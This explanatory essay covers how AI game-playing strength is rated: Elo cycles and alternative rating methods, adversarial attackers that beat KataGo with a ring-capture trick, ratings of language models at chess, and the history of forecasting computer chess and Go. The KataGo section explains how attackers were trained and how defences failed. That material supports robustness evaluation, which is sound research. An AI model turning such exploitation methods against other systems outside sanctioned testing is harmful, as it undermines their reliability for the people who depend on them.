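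The 2,200 figure also looks like a misreading. DeepMind's 2016 paper gives about 1,500 for AlphaGo's policy network playing alone, and 2,177 for a version that searched without rollouts. If so, QZero's network would be about 500 points stronger than AlphaGo's, provided the two ratings were on the same scale.

DeepMind's ratings and QZero's aren't directly comparable. DeepMind's come from games between programs, with Fan Hui as the anchor, while QZero's comes from a rank it earned against people on a platform that Liu and Wang don't name. Ranks vary widely between systems. One contributor to *LZ's progression* lists a rank of 2 kyu with the American Go Association and 3 dan on the Fox server, which is four grades higher. At 230 points per grade, that difference would be over 900 points, more than any gap between QZero and AlphaGo's network. Liu and Wang also don't say how many games QZero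 played.

Liu and Wang's training curve is even weaker evidence. It shows the sum of the latest network's win rates against stored earlier versions, and they interpret its nearly straight rise as steady improvement. But if the number of stored versions kept growing, the sum would rise even after progress had stopped, because each new version would add a win rate of about one half.

The online rank does support the more modest claim that a small team can now train a Go network to strong amateur level from scratch, without search. It doesn't show that QZero's method uses compute more efficiently than AlphaGo Zero's. Liu and Wang leave that question open. To answer it, someone would have to train a network with each method on the same seven graphics cards and test both against the same outside opponents.

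## Checking a high rating against unfamiliar opponents

Outside opponents are a better test than a program's own earlier versions, but a pool of them can still leave out an opponent that would beat the program. Researchers found such an opponent for KataGo, a Go program far above human level. The attacking program beat KataGo in almost every game but plays ordinary Go at about the level of a novice, so no single rating can describe both results.

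### Cycles that a rating cannot show

Suppose A wins 90% of its games against B, B wins 90% against C, and C wins 90% against A. Each player scores 50% overall, so all three get the same rating, and the Elo formula wrongly predicts an even score in each match. This pattern is called non-transitivity, and rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case.

If an exact copy of B joins the pool, A gains an opponent it usually beats, and C gains one it usually loses to. If every pair plays equally often, the best-fitting ratings put A 72 points above the two Bs and C 72 points below them. A's 144-point lead over C predicts a score of 70%, but A still scores only 10% against C. As more copies of B join, A's lead over C approaches 763 points, although no player has changed how it plays. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, warn that copies can inflate ratings in this way.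 Ratings from a training run are especially prone to this because the pool consists mostly of closely related players.

Testers can check for cycles by converting each match score into a rating gap. If Elo fits the results, A's lead over B, B's lead over C and C's lead over A add up to zero. In the example above, each lead is about 382 points, so the sum is about 1,145.

Balduzzi and colleagues examined a cycle in DeepMind's 2016 results. A version of AlphaGo that relied on its value network won 70% of its games against one that relied on its policy network. The policy version won every game against Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. Elo ratings fitted to the results of eight programs predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings. Both AlphaGo versions were cut down from the full program, so the cycle is weak evidence about the full program's rating.

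Cycles may be rarer among strong players. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games such as Go become more transitive as skill increases. They compared real games to a spinning top, with strength as its height and the amount of cycling as its width. Very weak players lose to almost everyone, and near-perfect players leave little to exploit. Players in between have many styles, each with its own weaknesses.

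*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found this shape in chess results. It treated each band of ratings as one player and looked for the mix of players that no other player could beat on average. The players in that mix formed the top cluster, and repeating the search without them gave the next one. In a large cluster, many players beat one another in circles, and the largest clusters were at middling strength. But such a study covers only the players in its data, and it may be that none of them trained to beat one particular opponent.

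### What the alternatives to Elo change

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a multidimensional Elo rating, which gives each player two extra numbers, a and b, besides the rating r. The predicted gap between players i and j is

gap = rᵢ − rⱼ + (aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ)

If a and b are coordinates on a map, three players at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the zero point each get the same lead over the next. This reproduces the 90% cycle even though all three have the same r. For the eight Go programs, this rating predicted the right winner in all three pairings of the cycle. However, it used up to 24 numbers to describe 28 pairings, so a closer fit was expected.

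Elo can also misrank players when there is no cycle, as Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Suppose a cautious player draws 98 games in 100 against everyone and wins the other two, for a score of 51%. An aggressive player scores 49% against the cautious player but 95% against a third player. The cautious player beats both, yet Elo rates the aggressive player 107 points higher because that player's average score is higher.

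Bertrand and colleagues drop r and keep only the term in brackets, which they call a disc rating. It reduces to ordinary Elo if every b equals 1. The ratings describe a cycle if the zero point lies inside the shape the players form on the map, and a ranking if it lies outside. The disc rating puts the cautious player first, and Bertrand and colleagues report that it also predicted results from real games better than Elo.

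Balduzzi and colleagues' other proposal, Nash averaging, rates players by their expected score against the mix of players that nobody can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, that mix is one third of each. A second rock would split rock's third with the first, so adding copies of a player doesn't change the ratings. But Nash averaging can discard useful information. In Bertrand and colleagues' example, the unbeatable mix is the cautious player alone. The other two players both score 49% against that player, so they tie, even though one of them scores 95% against the other.

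Nash averaging can also change a ranking when programs are rated on tasks instead of opponents. On a set of Atari video games, it rated humans level with the best programs, and Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that AI had not yet surpassed people on those games. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Nash averaging works only for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and offers a more general method whose ratings also don't change when copies are added.

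Multidimensional Elo, disc ratings and Nash averaging rank players in the same order as Elo when the leads between them add up as Elo assumes. The rankings can still differ when there are no cycles, as the cautious player shows. No rating method can correct for opponents missing from the game results.

### How a weak program beats KataGo

KataGo is an open-source program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Wang and colleagues expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They trained an attacker in these steps:

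1. The attacker's network starts with random weights and plays against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, because copying KataGo's would merely produce another ordinary Go player.
2. During its tree search, the attacker uses its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It can query KataGo's network but has no access to the weights.
3. It begins against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, the researchers switch to later versions and then give KataGo more search.

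The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. KataGo passed because it seemed far ahead, the attacker passed too, which ended the game, and the attacker had more points under the computer rules. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

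They repeated the training against this defended version and got a different attack. The new program builds a small group that looks dead and lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones. It then slowly surrounds and captures the ring from outside. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The team estimates that this attacker was trained with 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo's results improved only slowly with more search. At ten million simulations, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

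A tester who saw only the match at 4,096 simulations would rate the attacker more than 600 points above KataGo. But when Wang and colleagues let the public play it on the KGS server, its rating settled at around 17 kyu after more than 2,300 games, and a novice on the team also beat it. The attacker was at some disadvantage because its search predicted KataGo's replies instead of a person's, but the team doubts that a better model of its opponents would have helped much.

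People can use the same attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on KGS. He also won when he gave it nine handicap stones, which are worth roughly 2,000 rating points by the usual conversion. Other players have since repeated the attack against several leading Go programs.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, programs that even the best human players almost never beat. Wang and colleagues also cite a parallel experiment in which Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a replica of AlphaZero. That attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 simulations per move.

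### Defences and new attacks

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against the new network at only 32 simulations. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 simulations.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that such networks learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on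 large rings.

| Target | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 simulations | At 65,536 simulations | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer version | – | 78% | 467% |

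The share for the undefended network is 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The transformer's share is so large because its training was short, and it needed heavy search to reach top human level. Its defeat still shows that convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the vulnerability. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines both kinds of network, and Tseng and colleagues describe the combined network as more robust than a purely convolutional one but still vulnerable.

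Each defence stopped the attack it was trained on but failed against a new one. After the nine rounds, a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games when the defended program used 512 simulations, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The attacker used less than 5% of the defender's compute. Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This "gift attack" beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 simulations, but it also worked less well against deeper search.

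The nine-round defence made the network weaker in ordinary play. The original network scored 66% against the defended one when both used the same amount of search, a lead of about 115 rating points. A rating list without attackers would therefore rank the more robust program lower.

Tseng and colleagues suggest training a program against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two such methods, tested in the fighting game *Street Fighter*, produced players that were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent. But a program trained to exploit each player eventually won more than half its games against every one. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how well current versions would resist exploitation.

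### How much the weakness matters

KataGo's rating may accurately measure its strength against ordinary opponents but not its general competence at Go. Alternatively, the ring attack may be a rare exception that hardly matters for rating trends.

The second reading seems more accurate for measuring trends. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before their attack. Even if AlphaGo had the same flaw, it still beat Crazy Stone and Lee Sedol. Several leading Go programs also share the flaw, so it doesn't necessarily distort comparisons between them.

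How much an attacker would lower KataGo's rating, and so how much of the weakness the rating would show, depends on how often the two play. Suppose KataGo scores 75% over 1,000 games against opponents who all have the same rating, which puts it 191 points above them. If it also plays ten games against the attacker, whose rating stays near the bottom of the pool, its lead falls to about 182 points. With a hundred such games, it falls to 110.

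The first reading is better supported when someone claims that a program is superhuman. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not take over at any point in a game and reliably do much better. KataGo fails this test because almost any amateur would save the ring by capturing the small group inside it.

Robustness can improve along with ratings, but not necessarily at the same pace. A version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through its training, playing without search, lost every game to a simple program that placed stones at random near the edge. The much stronger 2022 network, playing Black without search, still lost 45% of its games to that program. With four or more simulations per move, both versions were hard to beat this way.

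It is also unclear how many such weaknesses remain. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* distinguishes between having one or two bugs that more training could remove and having an endless supply of new exploits. The evidence falls between the two. Most of the attacks that work reliably are variants of the ring, but training on some rings didn't protect KataGo against others, and the gift attack is a separate flaw. Wang and colleagues found that attacks on defended networks need more compute to reach the same win rate, so with enough training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might eventually take too much compute to be practical.

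### What to add to a match

An assessor should choose opponents that differ in method as well as strength, such as older engines, human players and programs from other teams. They should also report the score of every pairing, because overall ratings hide cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The assessor should also train an opponent specifically to beat the system, and report how much compute that took, what access the opponent had and how much search each side was allowed. Tseng and colleagues measure robustness by the least compute that produces a successful attacker. Testers can only find an upper limit for that number, since a better training method might succeed with less, and a failed attack doesn't prove that the system is safe. After any fix, the assessor has to train a new attacker, because the old one will usually lose. Varying the system's thinking time also helps.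 If extra time improves the system's score against the attacker much more slowly than against a fixed version of itself, search doesn't easily repair the weakness.

Unusual starting positions can reveal mistakes that would rarely come up in a system's own games. Testers can write such positions by hand, as Wu did for KataGo's training, or search for them automatically. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for a varied set of situations that a game-playing program handles badly. It doesn't need to train an attacker, so it needs much less computation than the method used on KataGo. The tests should also use the full-size game. The ring attacker won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, so a test against it on the 9 by 9 boards common in research would have missed the weakness.

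## Rating systems in games that have no list of earlier engines

Anyone testing a new chess program can choose opponents from four decades of older engines. Most games have no such collection, so assessors usually measure a new program against human players on a public rating ladder, a panel of experts, or a pool of scripted programs, which follow hand-written rules.

A ladder supplies thousands of opponents and shows how the system ranks among people. It shows a trend only if earlier programs also played there, and its ratings can drift as players come and go. Experts are a harder test but have time for few games, and if the system wins nearly all of them, the score gives only a minimum for its rating lead. Scripted programs can play any number of games and can be reused to test later systems. But a strong new system often beats them every time, and they show a yearly rate of progress only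 if they date from different years and have played one another.

### What the K factor does

A ladder adjusts two ratings after every game. Edelkamp (2021), in *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance*, gives the usual rule:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K is the most that one game can change a rating. A player rated 1,500 has an expected score of 0.09 against one rated 1,900, so a win would raise the lower-rated player's rating by 9 points with K = 10 and 36 with K = 40.

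With a large K, a rating follows real improvement quickly but also moves more with luck. If a player of constant strength meets equal opponents in a game without draws, each result adds a random error of K/2 points, while the rule removes a fraction 0.00144 × K of the existing error. The two effects balance when the variance of the rating is about 87 × K, which gives a standard deviation around the true value of about 30 points at K = 10, 42 at K = 20 and 59 at K = 40.

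Glicko and TrueSkill, two later rating systems, store an uncertainty for each player instead of using one fixed K, so a newcomer's rating changes more after each game than an established player's. TrueSkill describes skill as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Some sites display μ − 3σ, a cautious estimate that rises as σ shrinks. A player with μ = 50 and σ = 16.7 would have a displayed rating of about zero. If more games cut σ to 3 and left μ unchanged, the displayed rating would rise to 41, although the player had not improved.

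### The Generals.io agent

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand across a grid, see only the area around their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained by self-play alone, in seven days on four GPUs. The finished agent played on the public ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games and led all ten weekly standings that overlapped the period.

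The site shows μ − 3σ from OpenSkill, a relative of TrueSkill, but hides σ. Straka and colleagues therefore collected all 173,776 ranked games from the two months and calculated Elo ratings for all players, starting everyone at 1,500. To estimate how much luck affected the result, they drew 62 days at random from the 62 in the period, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the ratings from those days' games. They did this 20,000 times, each time recording the agent's lead over the highest-rated of the 14,613 other players. The lower bound in the table is the lead that 95% of these samples exceeded.

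| K | Agent's lead | Lower bound | Replays in which another player caught or passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 154 | +66 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 137 | −7 | 6% |
| 40 | 156 | −102 | 25% |

K has little effect on the agent's lead, but it does affect the lower bound on that lead. This is because the agent has to outrank the luckiest of thousands of players, and a large K lets a player reach the top of the ratings through a short winning streak. At K = 20, the highest-rated rival in 43% of the replays had played only 50 to 100 games.

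Straka and colleagues favour K = 10 because FIDE, the world chess federation, uses it for established players rated 2,400 and above. K = 40 is meant for new players, and ratings calculated with it reflect only about the last ten games. That is a fair objection to K = 40, but K = 10 probably makes the agent look too strong relative to the other players. Everyone started at 1,500, and with a small K a strong player needs many games to rise far above that. The agent played 1,147 games, while no one else in the top ten played more than 403. The agent's rating was 2,002 with K = 10 and 2,305 with K = 40, which suggests that the K = 10 ratings were still clustered near 1,500.

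A compromise is to keep K = 20 and compare the agent only with the 571 players who had at least 100 games. The lower bound is then +17, but the team chose that cut-off after seeing the data. The team's claim that confidence exceeds 95% in five of six rating settings also applies only to this smaller group. The OpenSkill calculations give the agent a 98–99% chance of being the strongest of the group, but that falls to 65–72% if we assume that uncertainty about a player's skill grows during inactivity.

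Direct games are better evidence that the agent surpassed the best people, since they don't involve K. The agent beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, and shimatetsu by 32 to 18. Those scores imply leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points. The second estimate is uncertain, because the lower bound on the win rate is only 51%. There is little sign that the two players had found a reliable way to beat the agent, as it won 12 of the 15 games they played after the two-month period.

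None of this gives the size of a jump. For that, the earlier bots would have to form a record:

| Program | Result against earlier bots | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| HASP (learned, 2018) | 77% against Flobot, a scripted bot | 210 |
| Human.exe (scripted) | Close to 100% against both | Large but unknown |
| zero v3 (learned, 2025) | 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe | 33 |
| New agent (2026) | 13–0 against Human.exe, 22–1 against zero v3 | At least about 230 |

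The new agent gained far more over zero v3 than zero v3 had gained over Human.exe. But the score in the second row is too close to 100% to convert into rating points, so there is no earlier yearly gain to divide the new one by.

### Dota 2, StarCraft II and Stratego

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a battle game between teams of five. During training, OpenAI tracked its progress with TrueSkill ratings from games against a fixed set of reference versions. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 with a reduced selection of characters. A team equal to OG would win 2–0 one time in four, so the match alone is weak evidence of how large the lead was. OpenAI Five also won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public, but that pool included players far below professional level.

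AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, got its rating by playing people on the game's ladder. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster level with each of the game's three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players, though the remaining 0.2% included the best of them.

Stratego is a board game in which each side hides the identity of its pieces. DeepMind's DeepNash won 84% of its games against experts on the Gravon website in 2022 and reached the site's all-time top three. Straka and colleagues credit DeepNash with "top-level play" and describe a newer system, which Sokota and colleagues published in 2026, as superhuman. These labels rank the newer system higher but don't show how many rating points separate the two.

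All three games had earlier bots, but none had a long list of them rated on the same scale as the new system. The long-running StarCraft bot contests used the original game, not StarCraft II. The jumps may well have been large, but without such a list nobody can express them in years of earlier progress.

Luck also narrows the range of Elo ratings in games with dice or cards. Edelkamp cites an estimate that poker contains about as much skill as chess would if coin flips decided 75% of the games. Even a perfect player would then score at most 62.5%, a lead of 89 Elo points over any opponent, so decades of progress would have to fit within those 89 points. Poker researchers usually count winnings instead. *Game Arena* (2026), which describes a testing platform run by Kaggle and Google DeepMind, uses Elo to rate language models at chess, but rates them at poker by the big blinds (the larger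 compulsory bet) won per 100 hands.

### How testers rate language models at chess

General language models learn chess as a by-product of training on text. Testers rate them against engines of known strength or against one another.

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) first had each model play 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. The better models then played the engine Dragon 1, which has adjustable skill levels. Level 1 corresponds to a rating of about 250 on the website chess.com, and each further level adds 125. A model's rating is the number at which its expected total score equals its actual total score. For example, a model that scored 20 out of 30 against level 3 (rated 500) and 10 out of 30 against level 5 (rated 750) would be rated 625, give or take 94 points. The strongest model rated this way, OpenAI's o3 at its low reasoning setting, reached 758.

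*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* is a public list that calculates ratings with Glicko-2. Its anchors are several players from the chess website Lichess whose ratings are held fixed. They include a player that moves at random, set at 400, and two versions of Maia, a neural network that imitates human players. Game Arena has AI models play each other, fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results, and sets the weakest AI model's rating at zero.

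These are three different scales. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) adds that even "Stockfish" can mean opponents of many different strengths, because testers can adjust how well it plays. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reviewed 13 papers on chess language models and found that only five estimated a rating, each under different conditions.

### Illegal moves

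Unlike chess engines, language models lose some games by attempting illegal moves, and these losses heavily affect their ratings. In Kolasani and colleagues' test, a model may ask for a list of legal moves, but it loses if it fails to give a valid action three times in one turn of the conversation. Against an opponent that moved at random, models without special training in reasoning lost 72% of their games this way and won under 1%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, lost 24% this way and won 45%.

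The Lichess-based list allows one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. GPT-4's first attempt at a move was legal 87% of the time. Even if it forfeited only after two illegal attempts in a row, and the retry failed as often as the first attempt, GPT-4 would forfeit half its games within 40 moves. Its rating is 6, almost 400 points below a player that picks legal moves at random. Much of the early rise in these ratings therefore comes from models learning to finish a game without forfeiting.

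Giving a model a list of legal moves can greatly change its ranking. *ChessArena* (2025) ranked one small model with chess training fifth with the list and 28th without it. No language model in that test ranked above Maia-1100, the version of Maia that imitates players rated around 1,100.

### Published ratings from 2023 to 2026

The next table takes selected models from the November 2026 copy of the Lichess-based list. The words in brackets are reasoning settings.

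| Released | Model | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | −500 | −588 to −412 | 299 |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 |
| Sep 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1,643 | 1,545 to 1,741 | 118 |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | 148 | 33 to 262 | 83 |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | 1,334 | 1,079 to 1,589 | 27 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 1,963 | 1,813 to 2,112 | 51 |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (medium) | 2,037 | 1,923 to 2,152 | 60 |
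| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1,996 | 1,895 to 2,096 | 61 |
| Nov 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2,243 | 2,038 to 2,449 | 13 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is an outlier. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate of about 1,750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, close to the Instruct version's rating on this list. Three years after that estimate, the Instruct version was still the highest-rated model on the list without a reasoning mode.

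In September 2025, Saplin wrote in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that GPT-5, a reasoning model, could beat an average chess.com player. Game Arena had started that August with an exhibition that o3 won. Chessdom reports that its first full ranking used text input, no move validation and at least 40 games per pairing. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were at the top by February 2026. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) gives later ratings for 39 models, with Gemini 4 Carbon first.

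The same model's rating can differ greatly from one list to another. The last column comes from the leaderboard that grew out of Kolasani and colleagues' test, as Doroshenko quoted it in an April 2026 newsletter.

| Model | Game Arena | Lichess-based list | LLM Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | – | 1,085 | 1,087 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,315 | 2,037 (medium) | 1,511 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,245 | 378 to 523, depending on reasoning setting | – |
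| GPT-6 Astra | 1,437 | 1,996 (high) | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,648 | 2,243 (medium) | – |

No fixed correction would make these columns agree. GPT-5 has nearly the same rating on two lists, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings on those lists differ by over 500 points. GPT-5.5 is 70 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on Game Arena and about 1,500 behind on the Lichess-based list. Illegal moves may explain part of this difference, since GPT-5.5 makes them several times as often, but its size suggests that the lists measure partly different abilities.

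### A separate record, and a short one

The ratings within a single list do form a record of their own, but whether they form a trend depends on which models are included. On the Lichess-based list, o1, an early reasoning model, is 142 points above GPT-4, a gain of 81 points a year. At that rate, o3 was a jump of 14 years' progress. If the record starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the earlier rate was 311 points a year and the jump was three and a half years. If GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is included, there was no jump, because o3 didn't set a new high. The earlier ratings are too irregular to support any of these three answers.

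Game Arena is more promising because its ratings have margins of only about 40 points. Between Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, the top rating among the leading models rose by 145 points, a rate of about 250 a year. Gemini 4 Carbon then raised it by another 188 points in two months, which put it about seven months ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on only seven months of results. The calculation would be more reliable with a few more years of results, if the older models stayed in the pool and the rules didn't change.

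Joining this record to that of the chess engines would be a mistake, partly because the link between them is weak. Eubos, the strongest anchor on the Lichess-based list, has 63 wins and one draw from 64 games, so its results hardly help to determine the ratings just below it. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard* also warns that ratings from different pools aren't comparable. The numbers can easily mislead, as with Maia-1100, which has a Lichess rating of 1,628 rather than 1,100.

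Engine testers control the hardware and the time limit, while a language model's rating depends on how much reasoning it is allowed. Gemini 3 Flash is rated 328 at its minimal reasoning setting and 1,866 at medium, a larger difference than the Swedish list's entire rise from 1984 to 2002.

The two records also measure different things: the engine record shows how well people can make a computer play chess when that is the only aim, and the other shows how much chess a general model learns incidentally. Transformers trained specifically on chess belong in neither. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* estimates two of them at 2,630 and about 2,680 from games against Stockfish, well above the 2,243 of the best general model, though on yet another scale. A chart that combined all these systems would misleadingly show computer chess collapsing when language models arrived and then recovering at record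 speed, even though Stockfish kept improving throughout.

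## Using rating histories to forecast other AI progress

The chess and Go records can't be combined with scores from other fields, but researchers still use them as evidence of how quickly AI improves and how often it improves suddenly. We can test this practice by looking at forecasts for the two games, because people have made them since the 1950s and we now know how they turned out.

### Forecasts of a computer chess champion

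In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. They based this on recent developments and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing" (quoted in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*), but they had no measurement of that speed. Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. Simon also expected machines to handle, "in a visible future", the full range of problems that people can (quoted in Open Philanthropy, 2016).

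In 1968, the AI researcher John McCarthy thought a program would beat David Levy, an International Master, within ten years, and Levy bet that none would. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7. He lost to Deep Thought in 1989, 21 years after the bet was made.

Some experts then became too cautious. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts that a panel at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made a much better forecast in 1990, predicting that a computer would do so by 1998.

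The Swedish rating list would also have supported a good forecast. Its top rating rose by 61 points a year from 1984 to 1995, when it reached 2,306. At that rate, an engine would have passed Garry Kasparov's rating of 2,851 at the end of 2004. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the actual crossing to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902. This test slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because the 1995 figure probably includes a correction that the Swedish testers did not make until 2000.

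Deep Blue beat Kasparov nine years before that date because IBM built special chips for it, while the Swedish testers used ordinary computers. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, recommends tracking several "states of the art" for this reason. The best result on an average consumer's computer and the best result on the world's largest cluster are separate records, and forecasters should specify which one they are predicting.

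### Forecasts of superhuman Go

In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted they would be superhuman in four years. In an article for the Future of Life Institute, Brundage counts this prediction as one year off. AI Impacts dates superhuman play to 2017, which would make it two years off.

Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, expected grandmaster-level play to take another decade or more. Plaat writes that experts in computer games generally thought it was at least ten years away. Brundage doubted that this was the general view, because he knew of no rigorous survey. In 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose program essentially solved one form of two-player poker, and Bowling predicted it would take five years at most.

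| Forecast made | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | Computer chess champion within 10 years | 39 years |
| 1968 | McCarthy | Program beats Levy within 10 years | 21 years |
| 1990 | Kurzweil | Computer beats chess champion by 1998 | 1997 |
| 2011 | Yamashita | Superhuman Go in 4 years | 5 to 6 years |
| Before AlphaGo | Coulom | Superhuman Go in a decade or more | Much sooner |
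| 2015 | Bowling | Superhuman Go in at most 5 years | 1 to 2 years |

Extending a rating trend doesn't guarantee a good forecast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that Go programs were gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. Similar data could support very different dates, depending on which years were used for the trend and where the best professionals stood on the amateur scale.

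Zen, the leading Go program, reached 5 dan in 2011. The best professionals were at about 10 amateur dan if a professional grade is worth a third of a stone, or 16 if it is worth a full stone. Programs had improved by one stone a year over the long run, but a poster in the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* noted that Zen had been at 1 dan only two years earlier, a gain of two grades a year.

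| Rate of progress | Best professionals at 10 dan | Best professionals at 16 dan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 stone a year | 2016 | 2022 |
| 2 stones a year | 2013–14 | 2016–17 |

The forum member, despite calling the recent progress stunning, guessed that better-than-human play was perhaps ten years away.

Yamashita was also lucky, because the steady progress he assumed did not continue. In March 2012, when Zen reached 6 dan, voters in the forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) predicted when a program would hold 7 dan consistently. Of the 27 voters, 22 expected it within two years, and nobody chose three to five years. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7 dan range almost four years after the poll. Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have revised his forecast if he had repeated the calculation in early 2015. His original date was nearly right because AlphaGo's jump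 made up for the slow years before it.

The forecasts didn't account for a change in effort. Brundage reports that about a year before AlphaGo's victory, a gathering of game-AI experts generally agreed that a concerted push by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. They had identified what would break the trend but didn't give a date. Coulom's ten-year forecast might have been reasonable if only individuals and small teams had kept working on Go.

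Forecasting became easier once DeepMind had published AlphaGo's results. The day before the match against Lee Sedol, Brundage plotted AlphaGo's rating against the number of GPUs it used and extended the line from two seconds per move to the equivalent of five minutes. The line reached about 3,500, roughly Lee's level. Forecasters on the public prediction sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. AlphaGo won 4–1, though DeepMind had improved the program since publishing those results.

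Brundage's review of forecasting research found that short-term forecasts tend to beat long-term ones and numerical forecasts tend to beat qualitative ones. For AI, models tend to beat intuition. The chess forecasts fit this pattern, but the Go forecasts only partly do. Bowling was right without a published model, and Bostrom's forecast was off by about eight years even though he cited a rate of progress.

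### How long programs took to cross the human range

AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, to get from human beginner level to superhuman play. It estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 to 2017.

The starting dates are poorly supported. The chess date comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which gives a 1957 program a rating of about 800 without citing a source. For Go, the evidence suggests only that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. If the first Go program, from 1968, already played at beginner level, Go programs took 49 years to cross the whole range, the same as chess programs. These estimates therefore don't establish that Go programs crossed it faster.

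Programs went from beating a strong player to beating a champion much faster in Go than in chess. Eight years passed between Deep Thought's win against Levy and Deep Blue's win against Kasparov. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional, five months before it beat Lee Sedol. The comparison is loose because Levy and Fan Hui were not equally far below the champions, but that can hardly explain the difference between eight years and five months.

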